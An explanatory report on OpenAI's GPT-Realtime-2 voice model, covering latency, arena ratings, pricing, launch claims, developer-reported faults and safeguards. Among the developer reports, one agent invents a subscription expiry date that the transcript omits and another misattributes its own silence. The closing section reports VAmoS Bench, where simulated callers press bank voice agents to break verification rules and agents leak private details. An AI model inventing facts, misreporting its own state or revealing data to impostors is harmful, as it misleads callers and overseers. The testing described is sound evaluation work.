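| 0.5 | The API decides that the turn is over. |
| 1.6 | The agent says, "I'll check Thursday for you." The diary search starts while it is speaking. |
| 3.1 | The preamble ends, and the line goes quiet. |
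| 3.7 | The search finishes, and the practice's software asks for a new response. |
| 4.8 | The agent says that 9:30 is free. |

The preamble cuts the longest silence Pfister hears from almost five seconds to 1.7. The search and the second response take just as long with it, so Pfister still waits 4.8 seconds to find out about Thursday. A test that measured from when the API ended the turn would record 1.1 seconds.

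A preamble before a quick answer, such as the practice's closing time, makes the caller wait longer, by about the time it takes to say. Microsoft says in its documentation that preambles can reduce "perceived latency", which is accurate when the answer itself takes time.

Developers can measure how long callers wait by recording a call at the caller's end and timing the gap before the first useful words. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), a study from the freight company Freight Technologies, similarly reports the time to the "content response" and recommends measuring on the listener's side. It didn't test GPT-Realtime-2, but it found that OpenAI's newer GPT-Live took a median of 2.4 seconds to give a content response, compared with 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two cascaded systems. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-Live-1 at 1.24 or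 1.34 seconds to first audio, depending on the version. The two tests differ in language, task and phone connection as well as in what they count, so preambles don't necessarily explain the difference.

### The Speech Agent Arena

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a test in which people judge voice models by talking to them. Each participant receives a scenario, has a separate live conversation with each of two unidentified models, and must then choose the one they preferred. The participants are paid testers, not customers with a real problem to solve.

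In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the agent has to use tools, for example to order two different pizzas and a side for less than $45 including delivery. In the other 20, it only has to answer from information in its instructions, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives one scenario in full, and it resembles Pfister's call. The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new dental patient who wants a check-up on Tuesday at 9:30 or, if that time is taken, on the earliest free morning. The agent has to find her registration, look for openings and book one.

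Two AI judges assess each call that involves tools. The first checks whether the participant kept to the scenario, and the call doesn't count if they didn't. The second checks that the agent made the right final tool calls, with the right details and no unwanted actions. Numbers, dates and anything the participant spelled out must be exact, but the judge accepts a plausible misspelling of a name that was only spoken. This makes the test much more forgiving than τ-Elicitation, where one wrong letter is a failure.

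Artificial Analysis turns the participants' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will choose the higher-rated one, and a gap of 86 points corresponds to about 62% of direct comparisons.

The table shows some of the launch standings from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The rating for gpt-realtime-1.5 has no interval because Artificial Analysis fixes it at 1,000 and rates the other models relative to it.

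| Model and effort | Preference rating | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1,046 (1,016–1,076) | 74.6% (69.4–79.2%) |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 1,000 (fixed) | 85.1% (80.8–88.6%) |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 944 (917–971) | 89.4% (85.2–92.6%) |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 914 (887–941) | 89.8% (85.7–92.9%) |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 881 (854–908) | 84.7% (80.3–88.3%) |

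People clearly preferred gpt-realtime-1.5 to GPT-Realtime-2. Across its interval, GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort would lose about 58% to 66% of direct comparisons with the older model.

The evidence that it completes more tasks is weaker. Its lead over gpt-realtime-1.5 is 4.7 percentage points, and judging by the intervals, a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. The original gpt-realtime, which doesn't reason before it answers, did almost as well as GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort. Reasoning may help little on simple errands like these.

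Many developers on OpenAI's forum had found gpt-realtime-1.5's voice flatter than the original's, but the arena's participants preferred the newer model by 56 points. The complaints came largely from people working in languages other than English, while the arena's published examples are in English.

Callers can prefer an agent that fails at its tasks because they often can't tell whether it has done what it said. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort had the highest rating but failed about a quarter of its tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that an agent can sound as though it has completed a request even when the necessary tool call failed. The participant playing Joanne Mitchell never has to go to the dentist's on Tuesday, but a real patient would find out about the failure and might then think less of the agent.

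### Does speed explain the preference?

Speed probably matters, but the arena's results don't show how much. Artificial Analysis says ratings generally rise as time to first audio falls, and takes this as a sign that responsiveness contributes to a better conversation. GPT-Realtime-2 fits the pattern, since it is slower and less popular than gpt-realtime-1.5.

Among other models, faster responses didn't consistently go with higher ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high effort took about three seconds to first audio, the longest published time in the launch standings, but came second with a rating of 1,014. GPT Realtime Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, took the same 0.81 seconds as gpt-realtime-1.5 but was rated 88 points lower. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime was slightly faster, at 0.79 seconds, but was rated 797.

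Fifteen speech-to-speech models have both a launch rating and a time to first audio on the November leaderboard. The correlation between the two is about −0.05, practically zero. Without Gemini at high effort it is about −0.46, a moderate tendency for faster models to rate higher, but a pattern that depends so heavily on leaving out one model is weak evidence. The times also come from logic puzzles, and participants may have heard quite different delays because a question about a pool's opening hours should need much less reasoning.

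GPT-Realtime-2's low rating may have other causes. In the conversations Artificial Analysis reviewed, the models people liked most tended to respond quickly, but they also sounded more natural and made fewer strange noises. Preambles could have irritated people on short calls, although no one has published a test of this. More than half the scenarios need no tools and probably very little reasoning, so participants had few chances to notice the new model's main advantage.

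Comparing GPT-Realtime-2 at high and minimal effort doesn't settle the question either. High effort rated 33 points above minimal in August, but by late November minimal led by 925 to 908. Their times to first audio are now almost the same, so a large difference in preference would need another cause.

A more direct test would have participants talk to the same model in two calls, with the only difference being an extra second of silence before each reply in one of them. Any difference in their choices would then come from the delay. Artificial Analysis has not published such a test. Its later results suggest that a model can be popular without being faster than GPT-Realtime-2. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live takes 1.18 seconds to produce its first audio, slightly longer than GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, and had a rating of 1,083 in late November. At that rating, people would choose it over GPT-Realtime-2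 in nearly three out of four comparisons.

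## What does it cost to run?

The price of a GPT-Realtime-2 token depends on whether it carries sound, text or images, and on whether the model reads it or produces it. OpenAI's page for the model gives these prices per million tokens:

| | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | $32.00 | $0.40 | $64.00 |
| Text | $4.00 | $0.40 | $24.00 |
| Images | $5.00 | $0.50 | Not available |

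Cached audio, which the model has already processed in an earlier response, costs one-eightieth of the normal input price. This makes long calls much cheaper than they would be without caching.

The audio prices are the same as for gpt-realtime-1.5 and, according to a table Willison published in 2025, the original gpt-realtime. But the price of text output rose from $16 to $24. OpenAI's launch post doesn't show this increase because it gives only the audio prices.

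Of the two companion models, GPT-Realtime-Translate costs $0.034 a minute, or about $2.04 an hour, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs half that.

OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a particular region for models released on or after March 5, 2026, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. The surcharge would apply to GPT-Realtime-2, given its May 2026 release, but not to gpt-realtime-1.5, which came out ten days before the cutoff.

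### From tokens to minutes

According to OpenAI's cost guide, speech still converts to tokens at the 2024 rates. At those rates, an hour of caller speech is 36,000 tokens and costs $1.15, while an hour of agent speech is 72,000 tokens and costs $4.61. The agent's speech costs four times as much because it uses twice as many tokens at twice the price per token.

*Model Drop*, a newsletter post about the launch, presented these two figures as the cost "per hour of conversation". But the caller and the agent share that hour. If each talks for half of it, the new speech costs $2.88.

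Silence costs nothing, because the API's speech detection normally keeps empty audio out of the conversation. OpenAI doesn't charge for the connection either.

### Why a call costs more than its length suggests

Later turns cost more than earlier ones because the API sends the model the whole conversation so far each time it responds, and OpenAI charges for all of it as input.

Suppose Pfister's call to the dental practice lasts ten minutes and has 20 turns. In each turn, Pfister talks for 15 seconds (150 tokens) and the agent talks for 15 seconds (300 tokens). The model re-reads 450 tokens of history in the second turn, 900 in the third and 8,550 in the twentieth. The total for the call is 450 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 85,500 tokens.

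| Part of the call | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pfister's new speech | 3,000 | $0.10 |
| The agent's new speech | 6,000 | $0.38 |
| Re-reading, with no caching | 85,500 | $2.74 |
| Re-reading, all from the cache | 85,500 | $0.03 |

The audio for this call thus costs about $0.51 with perfect caching and $3.22 with none.

This calculation assumes that the agent's past speech takes up as many tokens when the model re-reads it as when the model produced it. An example in OpenAI's cost guide supports this. In the first turn, the user's message and the agent's reply have 20 audio tokens each. The user's second message has 25, which brings the total to 65. The guide lists 64 audio input tokens for the second turn, so the agent's earlier audio therefore counts in full, though at the input price of $32 rather than the output price of $64.

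Re-reading also grows much faster than the call. The longer calls in this table have turns of the same length:

| Length of call | New speech | Re-reading, no caching | Re-reading, all cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $0.48 | $2.74 | $0.03 |
| 20 minutes | $0.96 | $11.23 | $0.14 |
| 60 minutes | $2.88 | $102.82 | $1.29 |

Caching is automatic, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. If 90% of the history in the ten-minute call came from the cache, re-reading it would cost about $0.30, with the uncached 10% accounting for $0.27. A developer estimating costs therefore needs to know how much of the input is cached, which OpenAI reports after every response, with separate counts for audio and text.

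### Instructions, transcripts and tool calls

The estimate for the ten-minute call above covers only speech. If the practice's instructions and tool definitions take up 2,000 text tokens, the model reads them 20 times. This adds $0.16 without caching, or about $0.02 if caching discounts every reading after the first.

OpenAI counts the transcript of each spoken reply as text tokens in its usage reports. In the cost guide's sample report, a reply has 91 audio tokens and 30 text tokens. At about that ratio, the transcripts would add nearly $0.06 to Pfister's call, including the cost of re-reading them from the cache. OpenAI charges separately for transcribing the caller's speech, at the rate of the transcription model the developer chooses.

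A turn with a tool call normally needs two responses, so the model reads the conversation history twice. In the last turn of Pfister's call, the second reading would cost about $0.28 without caching and a third of a cent with it.

When a caller interrupts, the practice probably pays for the whole reply, including the part nobody heard. In *Realtime API Details (Costs, Usage, etc.)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked an older model to count to 100 and stopped it after it said 5, when it had already generated the numbers up to 38. The user concluded that OpenAI probably charges for what the model generates. This is consistent with OpenAI's guide, which describes charges by output token and mentions no refund for unheard speech.

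### Reasoning

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, but doesn't specify whether the voice model's reasoning costs the text price of $24 per million tokens or the audio price of $64. The text price seems more likely, because nothing suggests that the model reasons in audio.

If the agent used 500 reasoning tokens before each of its 20 replies to Pfister, they would add $0.24 to the call at the text price, which is half the cost of all the new speech. At the audio price they would add $0.64. The 500 is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published typical numbers for any effort setting. Its general guide for reasoning models gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

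A higher effort setting carries no separate fee. A reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* explained that developers pay for the tokens the model uses. If a caller asks for the opening hours and the model answers with little reasoning, high effort should cost little more than low. And if the voice model discards its reasoning between turns, as OpenAI's text models do, the practice pays for each piece of reasoning only once.

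With 2,000 tokens of instructions, transcripts of the replies and good caching, Pfister's call costs about $0.59 without reasoning and $0.83 with it. Making the agent talk less is probably the easiest way to reduce this. Cutting its average reply from 15 seconds to 10 would save about $0.13. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends setting a length for each kind of reply, such as one or two short sentences for a direct answer, because the model follows this better than a general request to be concise.

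### What breaks the cache

The cache only works up to the first point where the input differs from what the model processed before. Instructions and tool definitions come at the start, so a developer who edits them during a call pays full price for everything after them. Near the end of Pfister's call, one such edit would cost about $0.27. Lengthening the pause that ends a turn shouldn't have this effect, since that setting isn't part of the model's input.

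Interruptions should also have little effect on caching. The API removes the unheard part of the latest reply, which is at the end of the history, so everything before it still matches the cache.

Developers can shorten the history by deleting old messages, replacing them with a summary, or setting a limit below the model's own so that the API drops old messages sooner. Any of these changes breaks the cache. By default, the API removes only as much as it has to, so once a conversation reaches the limit, it may drop something and lose most of the cache every turn. OpenAI therefore recommends removing more at once. Its sample settings limit the history to 8,000 tokens and cut it to 80% of that whenever it gets too long.

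This can still cost more than keeping everything. In a 60-minute call with the same pattern as Pfister's, those settings would cut the history about 26 times, and each cut would make the model re-read about 6,250 tokens at full price. Re-reading would cost roughly $5.50, compared with $1.29 for keeping the whole history with perfect caching. The two would cost about the same if the cache missed one token in 20. Above that rate, the limit would save money, but the agent would forget the start of the call.

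### Measured costs

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* reports the cost of running models on part of Big Bench Audio, the set of spoken logic puzzles. The figures are in dollars per hour of question audio, as of late November 2026.

| Model and effort | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | $3.07 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | $3.97 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | $4.14 |
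| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | $10.75 |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | $11.08 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal | $11.31 |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | $11.44 |

High effort costs about a third more than minimal effort, a modest increase for answering 25 percentage points more of the puzzles correctly. The gap between GPT-Realtime-2 and the other models is much larger and harder to explain, because OpenAI charges the same for audio with all of them. Caching can't explain it either. An hour of questions costs only $1.15 as input, so even free input wouldn't close a gap of more than $6.

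If the figures mean what they appear to mean, gpt-realtime-1.5 used about $10 of output for each hour of questions, enough for around two hours of speech. GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort used less than $2, enough for at most 25 minutes. The difference would make sense if the older models worked through the puzzles aloud and GPT-Realtime-2 didn't. GPT-Realtime-2.1 at minimal effort is more accurate and more expensive, which would fit if OpenAI had made the model talk through problems again. But that wouldn't explain why it costs almost as much at high effort, where it could reason privately.

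Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the gap, define this measure of cost in its methodology, or publish the length of the models' answers, so the cause is unknown. A company that moves from gpt-realtime-1.5 to GPT-Realtime-2 shouldn't expect its bill to fall by two-thirds, because if both agents give replies of the same length, the speech costs the same and GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning adds to the bill.

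### Rivals and per-minute prices

Several competitors have much lower list prices. The next table uses the same leaderboard, also as of late November.

| Model | List price per hour of speech, in / out | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | $1.15 / $4.61 | $4.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Not listed | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | $0.35 / $1.38 | $1.75 |
| Phonic 1.1, high | Not listed | $4.20 |
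| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | $0.03 / $0.18 | $4.42 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Not listed | $4.80 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | Not listed | $4.80 |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | $0.27 / $1.08 | $4.89 |

Google's models have the lowest measured cost in the table. Most of the others cost slightly more than GPT-Realtime-2, but nobody has explained why its figure is low. If it cost as much as gpt-realtime-1.5 or GPT-Realtime-2.1, it would be by far the most expensive model in the table.

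The two Qwen figures can't both be right for the same kind of use. At $0.18 an hour, the model would have to talk for about 24 hours to cost $4.42. The list price and the measured cost may refer to different services or dates. Small differences in the last column are therefore a weak reason to choose one model over another.

OpenAI now also sells voice by the minute. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists GPT-Live-1 at $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of the separate text model it uses for reasoning. Since November, OpenAI's price list has also included GPT-Live-1.1 at the same rate, and a standby rate of $0.02 for quiet periods in some sessions.

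When caller and agent talk equally, new speech with GPT-Realtime-2 costs $0.048 a minute, almost the same as with GPT-Live-1. GPT-Realtime-2 is cheaper when the caller does most of the talking, such as a patient describing a toothache at length, and more expensive when the agent does, such as when it reads out long explanations. GPT-Live-1 also charges its normal rate for silence, so if Pfister spends five minutes looking for an insurance card, it adds $0.25, while GPT-Realtime-2 adds nothing.

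Per-minute pricing also removes the charge for re-reading speech. An hour with GPT-Live-1 costs $3.00 before text model charges, while the speech in the 60-minute example above costs $4.17 even with perfect caching. Text model charges can easily cancel out this saving. Every 10,000 output tokens cost $0.10 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI also charges for input.

For companies that want to stay with token pricing, OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* lists a smaller model at $10 per million audio input tokens, $0.30 for cached input and $20 for output. The speech in Pfister's ten-minute call would cost about $0.18 with good caching, instead of $0.51. OpenAI warns that its mini models are worse at following instructions and calling tools, and recommends getting an agent to work with the larger model before trying the smaller one.

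## What did the first businesses and developers find?

Three of OpenAI's launch customers published figures for GPT-Realtime-2, and all three reported large gains.

| Company | What its agent does | Reported result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Searches for homes and books tours | Successful calls rose from 69% to 95% | Zillow's "hardest adversarial benchmark", after changes to the instructions |
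| Glean | Answers employees' questions using their company's own information | Helpfulness rose by 42.9% in relative terms | Internal evaluation |
| Genspark | Phones businesses on a user's behalf | "Effective conversation rate" rose by 26%, with fewer dropped calls | Not described |

Zillow's figures come from Josh Weisberg, its head of AI, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch post. Glean and Genspark announced theirs on X, and Latent Space's *GPT-Realtime-2, -Translate, and -Whisper* (2026) reported them. These statements don't give enough detail for an outsider to repeat any of the three tests.

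### Zillow's 26 points

An adversarial benchmark is a set of cases designed to make an agent fail. Zillow's might include callers who ask which neighbourhoods have "the right sort of people", because American fair housing law restricts how an agent can answer. Weisberg said GPT-Realtime-2 was also more robust on fair housing rules, but did not give a figure.

The 26-point gain is large. If both percentages come from the same calls, failures fell from 31 in 100 to 5. But Zillow changed its instructions as well as its model, and Weisberg doesn't make clear whether the older model also got improved instructions. If it didn't, some of the gain comes from the rewritten instructions.

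That share could be big. In Ray and Barres's test, better instructions alone roughly doubled or tripled GPT-Realtime-2's score. Separating the effect of the model from that of the instructions would take four results, one for each model with each set of instructions, and Zillow has published two.

The results also depend on which calls Zillow used for the test. If Zillow collected calls that its existing agent had failed, the older model started at a disadvantage. And if the team improved the instructions using the same calls, the agent may score below 95% on new ones.

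The result is still useful to Zillow, which needs an agent that works even if it doesn't know why. Another company choosing a model would get the fairest comparison by writing the best instructions it could for each one.

### What a launch customer can show

Glean's 42.9% increase in helpfulness is hard to interpret without a starting point. The share of helpful answers could have risen from 35% to 50%, or from 63% to 90%. An increase from seven helpful answers to ten would also give the same percentage.

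Genspark's measure is unclear in a different way. Its agent, Call for Me, handles bookings, information requests and simple problems in several languages, according to CX Today's *AI Calling At Scale*. An "effective" conversation could be one that secures a booking, or just one in which the restaurant stays on the line. The article also gives a call success rate of 94.3% for the phone service that Genspark gets from Twilio, but that probably measures whether calls connect.

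OpenAI also chose which customers to present. It had already published a case study about Genspark's use of the Realtime API (OpenAI, 2025). It would be unlikely to feature a company whose results got worse in a launch post. The three figures are therefore good evidence that a capable team can improve a real product with GPT-Realtime-2, but they are almost no help in estimating how much a typical team would gain.

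Glean put the technology into its product. Its administrator page *Real-time voice* lists GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the model in earlier versions and GPT-Live-1 as the current default.

Press coverage was mostly favourable, though much of it relied on OpenAI's own material. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling* (2026) wrote that voice agents were getting closer to "doing more than waiting their turn to speak", although GPT-Realtime-2 still takes turns with the user. The Decoder called the preambles "stalling tricks". *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* welcomed the control over speed and reasoning but considered the model slow. The Next Web noted that developers still had to build their own guardrails, testing and escalation, but repeated Zillow's figures without mentioning the new instructions. *Model Drop* misreported the benchmark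 result as a gain on "a production deployment".

### A game company's test

Weekend, which makes voice-controlled games for televisions, ran the most detailed test by a company outside the launch group. *Benchmarking speech-to-speech models for AI games* (Ng, 2026) describes the test, which uses one scene from Weekend's fantasy game Wit's End. The model has to narrate the story, play a mischievous sprite called Sylas and enforce the rules of a puzzle.

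The player must use a blue candle, a silver bell and a cracked mirror, in that order, to solve the puzzle. The model has to reject decoys and invented solutions, keep track of what the player has done, and call the right tools when the scene ends. Simulated players interrupt and correct the model, give up, and try "blood-magic", which the model should treat as part of the game and not as a sign of self-harm.

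The first three scores below are percentages of checks passed. The silence and noise column comes from a separate test and gives the percentage of checks failed, so lower is better.

| Model and effort | Overall | Complex rules | Style and recovery | Silence and noise failures | Median time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | 93.6% | 89.8% | 92.1% | 12.9% | 1.37 s |
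| GPT-Realtime-2, low | 88.4% | 76.0% | 90.5% | 21.4% | 1.20 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 87.3% | 73.2% | 89.2% | 12.9% | 1.10 s |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 88.4% | 78.4% | 84.9% | 5.7% | 0.70 s |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 81.5% | 64.9% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.89 s |

These results include low effort, the default setting, which Artificial Analysis leaves out. At low effort, GPT-Realtime-2 beat gpt-realtime-1.5 by about seven points overall, more than the margins of error can explain, but tied with the original gpt-realtime. A company still using the original would have scored higher on this test only by choosing medium effort, which would have made its players wait almost twice as long for the first sound.

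GPT-Realtime-2 was also worse than both older models at ignoring silence and noise. It sometimes responded as if a player had spoken, and higher effort didn't reliably help. Ng suggests that the game's software should filter out such audio before the model can respond. OpenAI later said that GPT-Realtime-2.1 handled silence and noise better.

The test covered one scene from one company's game, and a script took the place of human players. But Weekend compared all the models on the same task and also published the results that didn't favour its preferred choice.

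### First impressions and early faults

Some experienced developers were enthusiastic from the start. Kwindla Kramer of Daily, whose team built a voice-agent test described in Ultravox (2026), tried GPT-Realtime-2 as a spaceship's computer in a game with many tools. Kramer called it the first OpenAI speech-to-speech model good enough for agents that do "real work", according to Latent Space, which gives Kramer's name as "Kyle Windland".

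A non-native English speaker in *New Realtime Voice Models in the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, found the voice clearer, better paced and easier to follow than before. Another developer called its English flawless but complained of a heavy accent in Hebrew. A contributor to *Gpt-Realtime 2: Experience so far?*, on the forum of LiveKit, which makes tools for live audio, thought the results were "quite a bit better". Another warned that LiveKit's software didn't yet let developers turn down the model's reasoning.

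Other developers ran into faults that did not show up in any of the launch figures. Their posts show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people whose upgrade went smoothly have little reason to post, and nobody knows how many calls the complaints are based on.

**Long silences.** One company upgraded an agent that books cosmetic surgery consultations. The developer's report, *Gpt-realtime-2 splits acknowledgment + next-step into separate turns, causing 5-20s caller silence*, describes a caller who asked for an appointment. The agent replied, "Let me check availability for you," then went silent for more than 20 seconds. It had called no tool and was waiting for the caller to speak. When the caller complained, the agent attributed the silence to a delay in "getting set to check options".

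The preamble, which is meant to cover a wait, created one here. The developer tried newer software, different turn-detection settings and an instruction to ask the next question immediately, but only the instruction helped, and only partly. Going back to gpt-realtime-1.5 with the same instructions, tools and settings ended the silences. That is fairly strong evidence that the new model caused them, at least when used with instructions written for the old one.

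**Replies that stop mid-sentence.** In the same thread, a developer with a Danish-speaking agent reported that it often stopped mid-sentence, sometimes mid-word. The developer first suspected that the model was wrongly treating its replies as complete. The session's events later showed that a content filter had stopped a harmless greeting. Developers can detect this by checking whether the final event marks the response as incomplete and gives the filter as the reason.

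**Speech missing from the transcript.** A research team used the model, through Microsoft's Azure service, as a shop assistant for device-protection plans. The team's *Bug Report* describes a conversation with a participant who said they lived in Germany. The agent correctly listed six plans, then offered to cancel a subscription and invented an expiry date. The transcript stopped just before the invented part, so the conversation would have seemed fine to anyone reading it. This happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing. Such a rare fault is easy to miss, especially for a company that checks its calls only by reading transcripts.

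### From 98% to less than 20%

The developer of WebPlanning-AI, scheduling software that businesses control by voice, describes the worst drop in these reports. The company had been building its product around the original gpt-realtime since November 2025. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, the developer asks OpenAI not to retire that model.

The software must turn each spoken command into an exact tool call, and some details belong in the call only under certain conditions. Suppose a tool should receive an end date only for jobs longer than a day. "Put Anna on the Lyon job on Thursday" should then produce a call with no end date. If the model sensibly infers that the job also ends on Thursday and adds that date, the call is wrong.

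The developer tested the models on a set of such commands. The original gpt-realtime got 98–100% right and took at most about four to six seconds. Its successor, gpt-realtime-1.5, got about 75%. GPT-Realtime-2 got between 0% and 20%, and some replies took up to 14 seconds. The developer attributed about six extra seconds per tool call to preambles and reasoning, and said the model often ignored the conditions in the tool descriptions. The developer also reported that GPT-Realtime-2.1 did even worse, but gave no figure in the post.

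The developer didn't publish the commands, their number, the instructions or the effort setting. It is also unclear whether the company rewrote its instructions for the new model. The existing instructions probably suited gpt-realtime unusually well, because the company had worked with that model for months. This comparison may therefore favour the old model. Zillow's may favour the new one for much the same reason.

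A success rate below 20% suggests that something specific went wrong with nearly every command. GPT-Realtime-2 can make ordinary tool calls, since it got about 90% of the final calls right in the Speech Agent Arena. The cause could be a single rule that the new model interprets differently, or the format of the tools. In *Gpt-realtime-2 objects in tool calling bug?*, dbhc reported that after an upgrade from gpt-realtime-1.5, calls stopped working when a tool expected a group of details inside one field. The thread includes a sample of the tool but no fix, and there is no sign that WebPlanning-AI used the same format.

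The original model wasn't reliable for everyone either. *Regression in Realtime API Model Behavior* reports that from January 2026, gpt-realtime gave different answers to requests for "two free days" and "two consecutive days", and answered that March 19 and 20 were not consecutive. It also failed to make some of the tool calls that users asked for. The product affected was another scheduling product, or possibly the same one at an earlier date.

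The only reply to WebPlanning-AI's developer came from a team having trouble with GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini. OpenAI did not answer in the thread, and nobody offered a fix.

### Complaints about GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini

That team makes cold calls with an agent that follows a detailed script. It spent two weeks trying to move from the older gpt-realtime-mini to GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, then went back. Someone, probably from the same team, posted a very similar list of complaints under OpenAI's announcement of the new models, so the two posts are best counted as one report.

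The new mini model narrated its own progress through the script, saying things like "Bringing you into the identity step…". Telling it not to do this didn't reliably work. The model also took examples too literally. When the script told it to continue if the person agreed, "e.g. 'Yes'", it could fixate on the word "Yes" and skip required steps. The team got better results by rewriting the conditions to describe what the person meant, but this took far more work than the old model had needed.

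In *Model gpt-realtime-2.1-mini not calling function tools in SIP Realtime*, another developer reported that a Portuguese-speaking agent that took gas delivery orders had stopped placing them. It collected and confirmed the order, then told the caller it couldn't register it. The same instructions had worked with gpt-realtime-mini. A second developer tried the posted code and got the expected tool call, and a third said the new mini worked better for their company than the old one.

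The cause was the instructions, which restricted when the agent could place an order. The old model had often ignored these restrictions, but the new one followed them. The tool calls returned once the developer changed the instructions. The developer still found the new model's Portuguese conversation poor and later moved to GPT-Live-1.

The older mini model also had tool problems. *GPT realtime MINI calls tools incorrectly*, a developer's report, describes an agent that agreed to transfer a caller, called the wrong tool and went silent. A team that remembers its old model as completely stable may have spent months working around such faults.

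### Why might a model that reasons more follow a script worse?

OpenAI's prompting guide documents two likely causes. GPT-Realtime-2 reads instructions literally, and conflicting rules now do more damage. A script that has grown over months can easily contain both "always confirm before acting" and "never ask unnecessary questions". An older model might balance the two sensibly, while the new one may follow whichever rule seems to apply. The guide warns developers that they will need to restructure some instructions after an upgrade. The gas delivery case fits this explanation well, although it involved the mini model.

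The other documented cause is preambles, which a strict script may not allow for. They explain extra speech and some of the extra delay, but not wrong details in a tool call. They could also explain the narration by GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, if that model gives a preamble at each new step of a script.

The planning developer believes reasoning changes how the model interprets those details. The example of Anna's end date makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The drop from about 98% to 75% also occurred with gpt-realtime-1.5, which doesn't reason before it replies, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

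Other tests of reasoning effort had mixed results. In Weekend's game, whose rules required the model to keep track of a changing situation, raising the effort from minimal to medium improved GPT-Realtime-2's score on complex rules from 73.2% to 89.8%. With Ray and Barres's procedure for recording a value, which was the same every time, the model scored lower at xhigh effort than at minimal. More reasoning may therefore help when a model has to work out which rule applies, but add little when the next step is already fixed.

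For software that needs exact tool calls, checking them in code is safer than relying on any of these models. Developers in *Realtime tools* reported that the Realtime API accepted values outside a tool's permitted list, even with strict checking on. A scheduling program can reject such a call, or remove an unwanted end date, before it changes anyone's calendar.

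## What safeguards does it have, and how well do they work?

OpenAI runs one safeguard itself during a call, a set of automated classifiers that monitor Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks the company's rules on harmful content. Most of the other protections OpenAI listed at launch depend on the developer.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Effect during a call |
|---|---|---|
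| Content classifiers | OpenAI | Can halt the conversation |
| Guardrails in the Agents SDK | The developer, who can choose to add them | Can cut off a reply |
| Ban on spam, deception and other harmful uses | The developer | None directly |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | The developer | The caller knows, if the developer complies |
| EU data residency | OpenAI, for applications based in the EU | None on what the agent says |

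OpenAI has not published how often the classifiers miss harmful speech or stop harmless speech. The second error may be why the Danish agent's ordinary greeting set off a content filter.

Developers must tell "end users" that they are talking to an AI unless the context makes it obvious. Pfister could easily mistake a natural-sounding voice at a dental practice for a receptionist, so the practice's agent should introduce itself as an AI. The rule is less clear for agents that make calls. When Genspark's agent phones a restaurant, the user is the person who wants a table, so the rule may not cover the person who answers.

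Data residency concerns the region where OpenAI stores customers' data. OpenAI's privacy commitments to business customers also cover the Realtime API, but neither measure makes the agent's answers safer.

### Guardrails that developers can add

Developers can use the Agents SDK, OpenAI's code library for building agents, to write rules about what an agent may say, such as a list of banned words. The developer's session checks replies against these rules, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. The checks run on the transcript during the reply and cut it off if it breaks a rule, according to another edition of the guide.

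GPT-Realtime-2 generates speech faster than it plays, so a check may finish before the caller hears the forbidden words if it is quick enough. The check also needs a complete transcript, so it would have missed the shop assistant's invented expiry date, which the transcript left out.

Cutting off a sentence doesn't undo an action either, so if the dental agent has moved the wrong appointment, the diary stays wrong. To guard against such errors, OpenAI recommends separate checks on tool calls and a pause for human approval before sensitive actions such as cancellations.

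### Rules in the instructions and rules in code

Two tests by Veris AI, which develops software for simulating calls, suggest that rules work better when code enforces them. The first, *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), had 11 voice agents each take 300 simulated calls to a bank's card service. The agents were instructed to share nothing until the caller had proved their identity, but they could look up the account before then.

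In about a third of the calls, the caller pressed the agent to break a rule. GPT-Realtime-2 handled 69.8% of these calls correctly, slightly below the average of 73.4%. It ranked ninth, although it did best of all the models on simple calls with cooperative callers (81.1%).

The agents usually refused to act for an unverified caller. They were much worse at keeping information private, and together passed only 35 of 99 calls in three scenarios that tested this. An agent could refuse the request and still reveal something useful to an impostor. Meyer and colleagues don't give GPT-Realtime-2's own score on these scenarios.

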